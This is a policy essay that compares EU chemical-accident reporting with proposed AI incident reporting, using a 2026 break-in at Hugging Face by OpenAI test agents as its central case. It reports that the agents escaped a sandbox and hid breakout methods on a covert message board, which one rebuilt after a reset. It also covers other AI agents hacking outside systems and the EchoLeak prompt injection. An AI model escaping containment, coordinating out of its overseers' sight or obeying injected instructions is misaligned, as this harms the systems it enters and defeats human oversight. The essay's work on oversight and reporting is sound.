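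The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how this applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer believed was closed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that has started operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each case separately.

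*Recital 115* in the Act's preamble also supports this side, because it describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself. OpenAI has also signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the period before release but is voluntary.

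Uuk's reading seems more sensible, because an agent running commands on Hugging Face's servers is no longer in a test in any useful sense, whatever its developer intended. Still, a company's lawyers could defend the opposite reading in good faith. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption is that broad.

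Removing this exemption would not be enough, although most of the public argument has been about it. If a model already on sale had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, its developer would still have had to determine whether the attack led to one of the four harms.

### Ten incidents and an eight-step test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a broader set of triggers and tried it on real cases. They worked from the law as it stood in April 2026, before the break-in. Their framework is a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and it borrows from rules in public health, finance and cybersecurity. An assessor works through eight criteria:

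1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does some existing exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not there has been harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
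5. Did a recognised kind of harm occur, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The researchers took each incident through the flowchart, as in a tabletop emergency exercise, and asked whether the framework would have reacted, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. Then they varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

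| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database of email addresses and access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
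| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns using AI-written articles | Escalate |
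| A pro-Kremlin network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

Under the framework, five incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. It worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. In the Moltbook case, the near-miss step worked as intended. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if an attacker had found the database first.

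The ricin case is harder because the flowchart's first step is to decide whether AI was a cause. An assessor can therefore drop a grave event with an unconfirmed cause before considering how bad it nearly was. Annex VI has no such step, because the operator of a plant that has lost two tonnes of chlorine knows what was released.

The exercise covered only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. It also had no independent list of correct answers, so it can show where a framework is difficult to apply but not how often it is right. Its criticisms of existing law do not depend on the scores, because anyone can check them against the legal text.

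One of those criticisms concerns triggers that apply only after harm is confirmed. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may know within days, but any damage happens later on computers the developer can't see. The victims know they were attacked but not which model the attacker used, so neither side can tell that the legal threshold has been crossed. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and the damage. The World Health Organization's rules already take this approach in public health by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

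Another criticism is that some legal thresholds are impossible to measure. Before a developer could detect an "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights, someone would have to list all the obligations, decide what counts as breaking each one, and find signs of it in the developer's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is also hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of seriousness. SB 53's numerical thresholds are measurable, but Gomez and colleagues point out that they exclude a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

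They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' disruption, effects in at least two member states, and a cost above €100,000. This method is close to Annex VI's and already applies to computer failures. An AI list could adopt most of these figures with little change. But the thresholds would not have reliably caught the Hugging Face break-in, because they also measure consequences.

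### An AI counterpart to the released quantity

The substance criterion works because tonnage, adjusted for the substance, is a fair measure of danger, and an operator can estimate how much was lost from how much is missing. AI has no equivalent unit. The nearest is the computing power used to train a model, which SB 53 uses to decide which developers it covers, but this doesn't measure the severity of an event, because a very large model can make a trivial mistake.

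An AI list could instead name events in which something dangerous escapes its containment. EU data protection law already does something similar. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach includes unauthorised access to personal data, so a company may have to report an intrusion before anyone has misused the data. The rule also applies if the intruder is an AI agent, but any duty to report falls on the organisation that held the data.

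The theft of model weights is the simplest candidate. Like a released gas, stolen weights are hard to recover, and the thief can copy them without limit. Reporting every theft would be excessive, since many models are free to download. The Code of Practice's commitment to protect models against theft (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025) does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. A reporting rule could use the same threshold, so that a theft would count only if the stolen model was better than those free to download. The threshold would rise automatically as public models improved.

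An agent leaving its test environment is the other obvious candidate, and Annex VI offers a way to grade it, because the annex sets lower thresholds for harm outside the site. An accident is reportable if it puts six people inside the site in hospital, or one person outside it. The threshold for property damage is a quarter as high outside the site as inside. An AI list could likewise include any case in which an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. An escape from the sandbox that stayed inside the developer's own network would count only if something else had also gone wrong, such as the agent interfering with monitoring.

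Such a rule would avoid terms like "loss of control" and "deception", which Arnold and Llerena warn are hard to prove. They argue that either should be enough to trigger a report but that neither should be required. The immediate-escalation step in the Gomez framework has the same weakness because it relies on loss of control. Whether an agent entered another organisation's server is easier to establish, often from logs. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify at once, as would two cases that Fischer and Presta describe. In the first, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. In the second, Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

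Help with making a weapon, the remaining item in the framework's immediate-escalation step, is harder to turn into a rule. Models routinely answer questions about chemistry and biology, and it takes an expert to tell a textbook answer from real assistance. The rule could require a report once the developer's own specialists had judged an answer dangerous, but then the developer would decide whether a report was due.

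All of these triggers require somebody to notice the event. A chemical operator can see that a tank is empty, but OpenAI has said it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it.

### Near misses and the cost of counting them

By September 2026, the idea of reporting before harm had institutional support. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. The Hugging Face case would be reportable only with both changes, because the first would remove the requirement for harm and the second would remove the exemption for testing.

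Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, which is a good reason to look for incidents inside the companies.

The summer's events also included a near miss that might have been worth reporting. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Küsters writes that the company later told a security conference that agents in separate test runs had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they passed on ways to break out. OpenAI discovered the board, reset it and closed the holes that had made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the attack on Hugging Face.

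When OpenAI first reset the board, no outsider had been harmed, and no definition in AI law clearly covered what had happened. OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a report, but other developers could have used it to check whether their own agents had a similar channel. Anthropic, Google and Meta all later disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, though there is no evidence that a warning about message boards would have prevented those cases.

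The objection to counting near misses is that there may be too many to handle. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts similar misbehaviour by AI models at tens of thousands of incidents. eMARS offers little guidance on handling that many, because countries send it so few near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also warn that people must check the alerts from automated monitoring, and that this work grows with the number of systems. Küsters notes that some of OpenAI's agents seem to have recognised in their written reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate, but these remarks were spread over millions of test runs and produced no usable alarm.

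The total also depends on what counts as one event. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that counted each agent's action separately would produce about 700 reports of a single failure. Annex VI, by contrast, treats a release as one accident regardless of how many valves leaked. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. For near misses, it probably makes sense to file one report per safeguard failure and record the number of occurrences in it.

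The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, because the resulting mechanisms may be "too broad to be actionable". The industry has an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the distinction is useful. Authorities need an individual report when an agent has entered a hospital's network, but not for each of 5,000 blocked attempts to leave a sandbox. A sudden rise in the number of blocked attempts could still matter a great deal.

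Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the reporting burden. Companies could report many events periodically, in anonymised and combined form, and send only a short notice when a full account would interfere with repairs. Regulators could revise the list as they learned which events are informative, removing types of failure that are already well understood. Changing thresholds would make it harder to compare one year with another, but that is probably a smaller problem than relying on an outdated list written in 2026.

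Counting near misses also gives companies a reason to monitor their agents less, because a company that monitors closely will find more near misses than one that barely looks, and will appear less safe. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger if a reporting duty arises only from a company's own risk assessments, because the company could avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. They propose minimum requirements for these assessments. Near-miss counts would similarly need a minimum standard of monitoring, and even then a regulator should not rank companies by the totals.

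A workable system would have two levels of reporting. Developers would report every event on a short list, including the theft of advanced weights and any unauthorised entry into someone else's system. For lesser failures, they would send regular counts with brief descriptions, and the authority would choose a few for a full account. This would keep Annex VI's test of technical interest and leave the choice with a public body. In the chemical system, the government can choose because inspectors and local authorities already know about many of the smaller events. An AI authority would know about lesser failures only from the counts and descriptions, so developers would have to supply them for every category, even those they considered uninteresting.

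## A central technical office

Any system for reporting AI incidents depends on somebody competent reading the reports. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, writers on AI governance have called for an official or centralised system because the independent databases lack cooperation from companies and governments. But a "central body" could do any of four jobs:

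1. holding the data, which includes controlling who sees the confidential parts
2. analysing it, by comparing reports and looking for patterns
3. investigating individual events, with staff who can visit the site and question people
4. enforcing the law, through fines, orders and closures

MAHB, the Commission unit that ran eMARS until the end of 2025, did only the first two.

### What MAHB did

MAHB is an office in the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, at Ispra in northern Italy. In *Major Accident Prevention Policy in the European Union*, Duffield (2003), who worked at MAHB, describes its remit as independent scientific and technical support to the Commission. MAHB collected accident reports from the national authorities, analysed them, and sent the results and all non-confidential data back to the member states. According to the European Environment Agency, under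 the old system a national administrator confirmed each report and MAHB reviewed it before publishing it. A separate Commission service has translated the reports into English since 2011.

MAHB also ran working groups in which national officials and industry experts wrote guidance on the vaguer parts of the law. It advised the Commission's environment department, which is responsible for the legislation.

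In 2000 an explosion at a fireworks company in the Dutch city of Enschede killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. MAHB held seminars on the accident, and the participants identified the classification of fireworks as the main problem. Seveso II classified explosives by how easily they ignite, which put all fireworks in one group. The United Nations' transport rules classified them by what happens after ignition, from a fire to the whole stock exploding at once. The Commission proposed switching to the transport classification.

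A year later, a warehouse in Toulouse exploded, killing 30 people. It held ammonium nitrate that had failed to meet its specification and was waiting for reprocessing. After another MAHB seminar, the Commission proposed separate thresholds for different forms of the chemical. The directive's duties would start at 5,000 tonnes for some fertilisers but at 10 tonnes for off-specification material. In both cases, specialists found the flaw in the law by discussing a single accident in detail.

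MAHB could not enter a site or fine anyone. National authorities investigated accidents, enforced the law and wrote the reports, so the quality of their investigations limited the quality of MAHB's analysis.

The US Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, sends its own investigators to accident sites, though like MAHB it cannot punish companies. It doesn't investigate every case in depth. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026) describes short reports on 13 accidents, each giving a probable cause based on information submitted under the board's reporting rule. An AI version of the board would need investigators with legal access to company logs. An AI version of MAHB would be much cheaper because it would need only analysts and other people's reports, but it would achieve little if nobody had investigated the incidents properly.

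### The move to the European Environment Agency

In August 2022 the Commission decided to move the accident database out of MAHB. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1979* (2022) requires the European Environment Agency (EEA) to set up and maintain it "on behalf of the Commission", and requires countries to use the new version from January 2026. The reasons were administrative, and nothing in the decision suggests that MAHB had done the job badly. The EEA already ran databases on pollution from similar plants, and the Commission wanted compatible forms, better public information, and an easier way to spot places where an accident at one plant could set off another.

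The EEA and MAHB developed and tested the transfer from 2023 to 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, MAHB's system stopped accepting reports, and the EEA received a complete backup, which it converted to a new structure. Each country then had to confirm its data before it could report new accidents. The EEA advised the official responsible to check that the number of reports looked right and to open one or two of them. These checks would catch a missing batch of reports but probably not an error in a single field.

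The transfer caused some extra work because the new system had no category for reports that countries had finished but MAHB had not yet reviewed. The Joint Research Centre had to reclassify these reports. Some became drafts again, and countries must resubmit them.

The required content of a report did not change, because a 2008 Commission decision still governs it. The procedure is simpler, with three stages instead of six. An EU reviewer must still approve each report before publication, but the EEA's manual does not identify the reviewer. It could be a chemical engineer who can tell when an explanation makes no sense, or a data manager who checks that the fields are complete.

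The analysis seems to have stayed with MAHB. The 2022 decision gives the EEA the databases and does not mention drawing lessons from them. In July 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Publications* still listed MAHB's bulletins, along with 17 sets of criteria for inspectors and a handbook on learning from accidents. The European Commission promised in 2025 to keep supporting countries through working groups, guidance and technical reports. The exact division of work is less clear. In June 2026, the Joint Research Centre's *Chemical accident lessons learning* still described the centre as the manager of eMARS, months after the EEA had taken over.

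### Whether data and expertise need to sit together

The Joint Research Centre says on its page that managing eMARS is a "key advantage" for its research. The centre has an interest in believing this, and the advantage looks small for most analysis, because anyone can download the published reports and MAHB's writers also use other open sources.

Moving the storage to the EEA probably did little harm, but moving the review away from the analysts, if that happened, could do more. A reviewer who sees a report before publication also sees the name of the site. If the explanation of a leak doesn't fit the substance involved, the reviewer can send the report back while the official who wrote it still remembers the case. An analyst who works elsewhere may notice the same gap years later, when nobody can fill it. It is too early to tell whether the move has done harm, because a report takes about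 three years on average to appear, so most reports on accidents in 2026 will come out around 2029.

An AI database could likewise be hosted by whichever institution has the most secure servers, as long as the analysts had a right to read the confidential parts and question whoever wrote each report. Security would matter more than it does for chemicals, because a report on a break-in by an AI agent may describe a weakness that other systems still have, which would make the database worth stealing.

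### The case for a technical office in AI

The argument for giving AI an office like MAHB runs roughly as follows:

1. Incident reports arrive in uneven quality and in different forms.
2. Somebody must make them comparable before anyone can learn from them as a group.
3. That work takes technical expertise.
4. Companies and governments confide more in a body that cannot punish them.
5. So AI needs a central technical office that is separate from the regulators.

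Chemical accident reports in the EU are uneven even though they share one law and one form. Duffield expected in 2003 that the numerical reporting criteria would make the data more uniform, but the European Commission still warns users of eMARS that reports vary considerably in detail, depending on who wrote them and how thorough the investigation was. AI has no common law or form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists four jurisdictions that had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China's rule makes companies report "illegal content", which is very different from an EU serious incident. Reporting can become even more fragmented, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates.

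It is less obvious that a central office must make reports comparable, since countries could agree on a common standard and apply it themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar by generally requiring countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. Experience with eMARS suggests that a shared form helps but isn't enough. Software could do more of the work now than when MAHB began. The OECD's monitor already classifies news stories automatically, and a current language model can translate and sort a report in seconds. But software cannot supply a fact that the company left out, so somebody has to notice that it is missing and have the standing to ask for it.

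Noticing such gaps takes expertise, and AI is in a worse position here than chemistry was. MAHB could draw on an established profession. It also did its own research, including on early detection of runaway reactions, the kind of accident that gave the Seveso directives their name. AI has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents, so an office would have to develop its methods while using them. Many of the people best able to do this are employed by the companies that would be reporting. The workload would also be heavier. eMARS holds just over 1,100 reports after four decades, according to the Joint Research Centre, and a small team can read that many. An AI database that accepted near misses could receive as many very quickly.

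### Do companies confide in a body that cannot punish them?

eMARS is poor evidence on this point, because companies reported to the national authority, which can close their plants, and never to MAHB. At most, the system shows that governments will share accident reports with an office that doesn't punish. Even that is doubtful, because MAHB belongs to the same Commission that takes governments to court.

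Better evidence comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, in which Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Industrial chemical accidents are not among the nine. Wei and Heim found that companies required by law to report usually report to a regulator. Agencies with no regulatory power tend to run schemes meant for learning. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals call for different designs.

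The best-known reporting scheme run by a body other than the regulator is NASA's confidential programme for aviation. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. The programme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

American railways tried to copy aviation's NASA-run reporting scheme. NASA runs the rail scheme too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. So a trusted, neutral recipient is not enough to make companies take part. Wei and Heim give several reasons to expect AI to be more like rail than aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

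Companies also fear lawsuits, which McGregor gives more weight than regulators. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar cases awaited the result. Reporting confidentially to a neutral office would not remove the risk of being sued. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

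An AI office would therefore probably need a law that protects the reports written for it, as well as a reputation for neutrality. Such a law could deprive injured people of evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect only the reports and leave the underlying logs available to the courts.

The office could also give companies a reason to take part. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to join its investigations because they gain access to information about the accident. An AI developer might similarly accept some exposure in return for early details of how other companies' agents had escaped.

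Another reason to separate the office from the regulator is that a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make it look bad. If the AI Office had examined a model and missed the flaw that later caused an incident, it would have a conflict of interest in writing the account of what went wrong. This reason holds even if companies trust neither the office nor the regulator.

There is still a case for a separate office, but its more realistic role is to receive copies of the reports that the law already requires, much as MAHB did, rather than mainly to collect voluntary admissions from companies.

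### Who could do it for AI

Four existing bodies are plausible candidates. None of them does what MAHB did.

| Body | Which of the four jobs it does | Access to confidential data | Staff | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Holds official reports, investigates, enforces | Strong: receives serious incident reports and can demand more | Regulators, with some technical specialists | Strong |
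| OECD | Holds and classifies public data | None by right | Policy staff, with outside experts | Strong, though governments control it |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | None of them jointly; members test models | Varies; often depends on agreements with developers | The strongest technically | Mixed |
| AIID | Holds and analyses public data | None | A small non-profit and its editors | Strong |

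The AI Office is the only candidate with a legal right to company information, but it would have to both learn from a company's report and decide whether to fine that company. For chemical accidents, the Commission avoided this problem by putting the analysts in its research service, away from the officials who enforce the law. It could do the same for AI, which would copy the eMARS arrangement most directly. The unit's coverage would be geographically limited, however, because it would see only what EU law requires companies to report.

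The OECD is the more natural host for wider coverage. It cannot punish anyone, and McGregor credits it with a common reporting framework that led the international standards bodies to start work on AI incidents. Chemical safety also provides a precedent, since OECD countries outside the EU can already send accident reports to eMARS voluntarily. The OECD lacks inside information, however, so governments would have to agree to send it their confidential reports. China, which has its own reporting rules, is not an OECD member.

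The main attraction of the AI safety institutes is their technical skill. These government bodies test advanced models, and several have done so before release. But developers have usually granted this access by agreement, so an institute that published a harsh account of an incident might find the next agreement harder to get. The international network that the institutes formed in November 2024 is a forum for comparing methods, so one of its members would have to hold the data. The AI Office represents the EU in the network, which makes it awkward for companies to speak freely there.

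The AIID has the most practice at reading and classifying AI incidents, and it has no power to punish, but companies have still not shared confidential information with it. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build a shared system around the database, and concedes that after eight years this has not happened. Wei and Heim found that most of its top contributors come from civil society. This is a slightly unfair test of whether companies would trust a neutral body, because the AIID publishes its entries and names the companies involved, so a company that reported an incident would be admitting to it publicly.

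McGregor now advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have ways of sharing information about software weaknesses and the politics are easier. This would suit a new office. The break-ins of 2026 were security incidents, they were few enough for a small staff to study each one closely, and several developers had run into the same problem. The OECD could host such an office with specialists on loan from the institutes, if the AI Office and its counterparts elsewhere were allowed to pass on what companies tell them.

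## Establishing and coding causes

Analysts can compare hundreds of accidents only if the officials who report them describe causes in similar terms. The eMARS form encourages this by combining written accounts with codes, fixed categories that officials pick from a menu. Commission Decision 2009/10/EC sets out what the form must contain, and the European Environment Agency's data model shows how the agency turned those requirements into a database.

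### The eMARS form

| Part | Free text | Codes and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident profile | Title; name and address of the plant | Dates; major accident, near miss or other; industry; Annex VI criteria met; other countries affected |
| Accident description | Timeline and parties involved | Release, fire, explosion or transport accident; whether each began the accident or was a major part of it; special circumstances, such as the involvement of contractors |
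| Site and installation | Description of both | Storage, process, transfer or transport; type of equipment that failed |
| Substances | Description | Hazard class, name and standard chemical number; tonnes directly and potentially involved |
| Causes | Description | Equipment, human, organisational, external, or other/unknown, with a detailed menu for each of the first four |
| Consequences | Description | Harm to people or the environment, cost, disruption; on or off the site; amount |
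| Emergency response | Description | Emergency and remedial measures taken |
| Lessons learned | Description | Themes |

Under causes, a corroded pipe would count as an equipment factor, an operator's mistake as human, poor training as organisational, and a flood as external. An official can select several groups and several codes within each, so they don't have to choose a single cause.

The 1976 Seveso release shows how coding causes might work. The plant had no instrument to measure steam temperature, which is an equipment factor. Staff stopped a batch partway, which is a human factor, or an organisational one if the company had no proper procedure for stopping. The Italian law that required a weekend shutdown could count as an external factor. Two careful officials could easily code this accident differently, which is a reason to keep a written description beside the codes.

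Codes let an engineer find the reports in which a certain type of storage tank failed without reading all the others, and let regulators count how often organisational factors appear. One such count found that management failings played a part in over 90 per cent of accidents, which helped to justify Seveso II.

The free text records details that the menus omit. In the agency's example, two workers are injured while repairing a pipe. The coded fields record two injuries on the site, but only the free text shows that they happened during a repair.

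Some of the codes remain unclear to the people who use them. Officials must mark each release, fire or explosion as an "initiating event", a "major occurrence" or both. In March 2025, more than 15 years after the decision that introduced the form, the European Environment Agency noted in its manual that it had not yet dealt with a webinar question about these two terms. The software's automatic checks are mainly for empty mandatory fields, so they wouldn't catch an answer that confused the two.

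### What the codes take for granted

An official cannot complete the form without entering the plant's name and address, which the public never sees. The equipment menus are designed for accidents where somebody can inspect what broke.

The form is also designed for accidents whose physical sequence investigators can reconstruct. When a tank cracks, they can examine the crack, measure how much of the chemical is missing and usually interview witnesses. They can work out that the release came before the fire, and classify each event as one of a few familiar types.

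The investigation also has to finish before the official selects the causes. A code chosen in the first week would often be a guess, and readers of the statistics would be unable to tell it from a finding.

A cause menu needs an option for unknown causes. The old version of eMARS offered "not known / not applicable" and "not identified" at the end of each cause menu. The agency pointed out that the legislation contains neither option and suggested removing them, so that an official who picked "other" would have to write an explanation. This would stop officials from skipping the question to save effort, but it might also push those who don't know the cause into guessing. An AI incident form should keep "not known" and add a field for the reason, because a cause that nobody has investigated is different from one that a company refuses to disclose.

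### Contribution, identity and explanation

Reports on AI incidents often merge three separate questions:

- **Contribution:** did an AI system help to bring about the harm?
- **Identity:** which system was it, and which company was behind it?
- **Explanation:** why did the system behave as it did?

Attribution means establishing whether a system contributed to an incident and which system it was. In a Seveso report, this is known from the start, for example because the chlorine came from a tank at a registered site. Investigators can therefore spend all their effort on explaining why the accident happened.

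An investigation of an AI incident can get stuck at any of these points. In the alleged ricin plot in India, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. When OpenAI's GPT-4o model became excessively flattering in April 2025, the system and company were known, but OpenAI still had only a tentative explanation.

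In the Hugging Face case, it took ten days to identify the source of the attack, from its start on 11 July until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed the attack but lacked the agents' records. OpenAI had those records and had not noticed the attack, so identification depended on OpenAI checking its own systems and then admitting its involvement.

GovAI recommends that reporting laws require more reliable attribution of agents. For example, a developer could send its agents' internet traffic through registered addresses, so that a victim could look up the company. This would help with ordinary accidents, but it would help less when an agent's traffic takes a route its developer didn't plan, and not at all when a criminal runs a downloaded model. A simpler rule that might help more would require every large developer to check its logs within a few days of a victim announcing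 an attack by an unknown agent, and to tell the authority the result.

A company's name is also not enough to identify the AI system involved in an incident. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model carried out the Hugging Face attack, and that the internal model was the main driver. A regulator needs the company's name to contact it, but engineers need the exact model and version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends including both in every report, so that investigators can group incidents from the same system and try to reproduce them.

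### The AI reporting formats

The OECD's framework is the most obvious starting point for an international form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its 29 criteria, selected from 88 in four sources, including the AIID and a product recall portal. Ten appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 were kept to fill gaps.

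Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version and the organisations that developed or deployed it are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying any of them. This makes sense for a form that anyone may submit, since a rejected job applicant may not know which model the employer used. But a developer reporting on its own model should have to identify it, and Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory.

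The framework covers contribution more carefully. Submitters choose one or more of six links between the AI system and the incident:

- direct cause
- contributing factor
- failure to act
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error
- failure to comply with the law

This list mixes contribution with explanation. "Direct cause" describes how large a part the system played, while "human error" describes why something went wrong. If a self-driving car misreads a sign and crashes because an engineer trained it on flawed data, both labels apply. One submitter might tick only "direct cause" and another only "human error", and an analyst would then count two identical crashes as different kinds of incident.

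The only fields for explaining an incident are a few optional short-answer ones on the training data, the model, unintended use and interactions between AI systems. Organisational failings barely appear, although the definition of human error mentions inadequate monitoring. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may need further guidelines to obtain information about causes from people with privileged access.

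The AIID, by contrast, hosts several taxonomies, or classification schemes, side by side. Sidhu and colleagues divide them into schemes for causes and schemes for harms. One cause scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure occurred. Editors mark each label as "known" or "potential", a practice that could be useful in eMARS too. Another cause scheme, from MIT, records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The harm schemes cover injury, financial loss, violations of rights and other harms.

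No single scheme covers the whole AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that as of September 2024 neither the AIID nor AIAAIC had a standard field for the cause, the severity or the version of the application.

Press reports also support only very broad cause codes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. A classifier attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. With inside information, an investigator might have found that the developer gave poor instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers. The broad code may be correct, but another developer can't tell from it what to change.

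The agent scheme in that paper is the most detailed on explanation. It has three groups of factors:

- **System factors:** the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors:** the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- **Cognitive errors:** failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out.

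The paper links each group to the evidence an investigator would need. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Public information did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. The two explanations require different repairs, and an investigator would need internal logs to choose between them.

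The scheme has no group for how a developer organises and supervises its work, even though two of the four levels in the aviation scheme it draws on cover this.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers only public disclosures about agents and other autonomous systems. It contains 487 records, the latest from September 2026, after duplicates among 602 candidates were merged. It codes how AI contributed to each incident as a separate question. An agent acted in 380 records, an AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on an AI's output in 36, and someone only obtained a response in the other two. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts a coding agent's reported deletion of a company's live database as harm, but EchoLeak as a demonstration, because no source documented harm to a customer.

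| Format | Contribution | Identity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMARS | Settled before the report | Settled before the report | Written account and cause codes |
| 29 criteria from Perset and colleagues | Mandatory, with six kinds of link | Optional | Optional short answers |
| AIID | An allegation is enough | Alleged developer and deployer | Optional taxonomies, covering part of the database |
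| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Taken as given | Exact model and system version | Three groups of factors, linked to evidence |
| Registry by Kumar and colleagues | Four roles, with a flag for doubtful cases | Vendor and target | Trigger and mechanism, with many unknowns |

The European Commission's approach to AI reports comes closest to the order of work in eMARS. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the first report must identify the product precisely but needs to give only a likely cause, and the definitive root causes can be given in the final report.

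### Blank fields and disagreement

Kumar and colleagues report that in 390 of the 487 records, or 80 per cent, the sources did not show whether the safeguards had worked. The agent's level of access to tools was unknown in every record. Companies may well have this information, but a registry built from public sources cannot obtain it.

The AI's contribution was also hard to establish, and Kumar and colleagues flagged it as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. Among the records in which an agent acted, 33 per cent involved real harm, but the figure could range from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how one assigns the disputed cases.

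It is less clear how often two people would choose the same codes. A second reviewer checked every record in the registry but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no rate of agreement. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. eMARS has a similar weakness, because the EU reviewer sees the national official's choices before approving them.

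Before adopting a list of AI cause codes, an authority could test it by having two officials code the same 50 incidents separately and comparing the results. It could then rewrite or drop any code on which the officials often disagreed.

### The Hugging Face break-in on an eMARS-style form

The break-in is a good case for trying the form because both OpenAI and outside researchers have investigated it. OpenAI's account is the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

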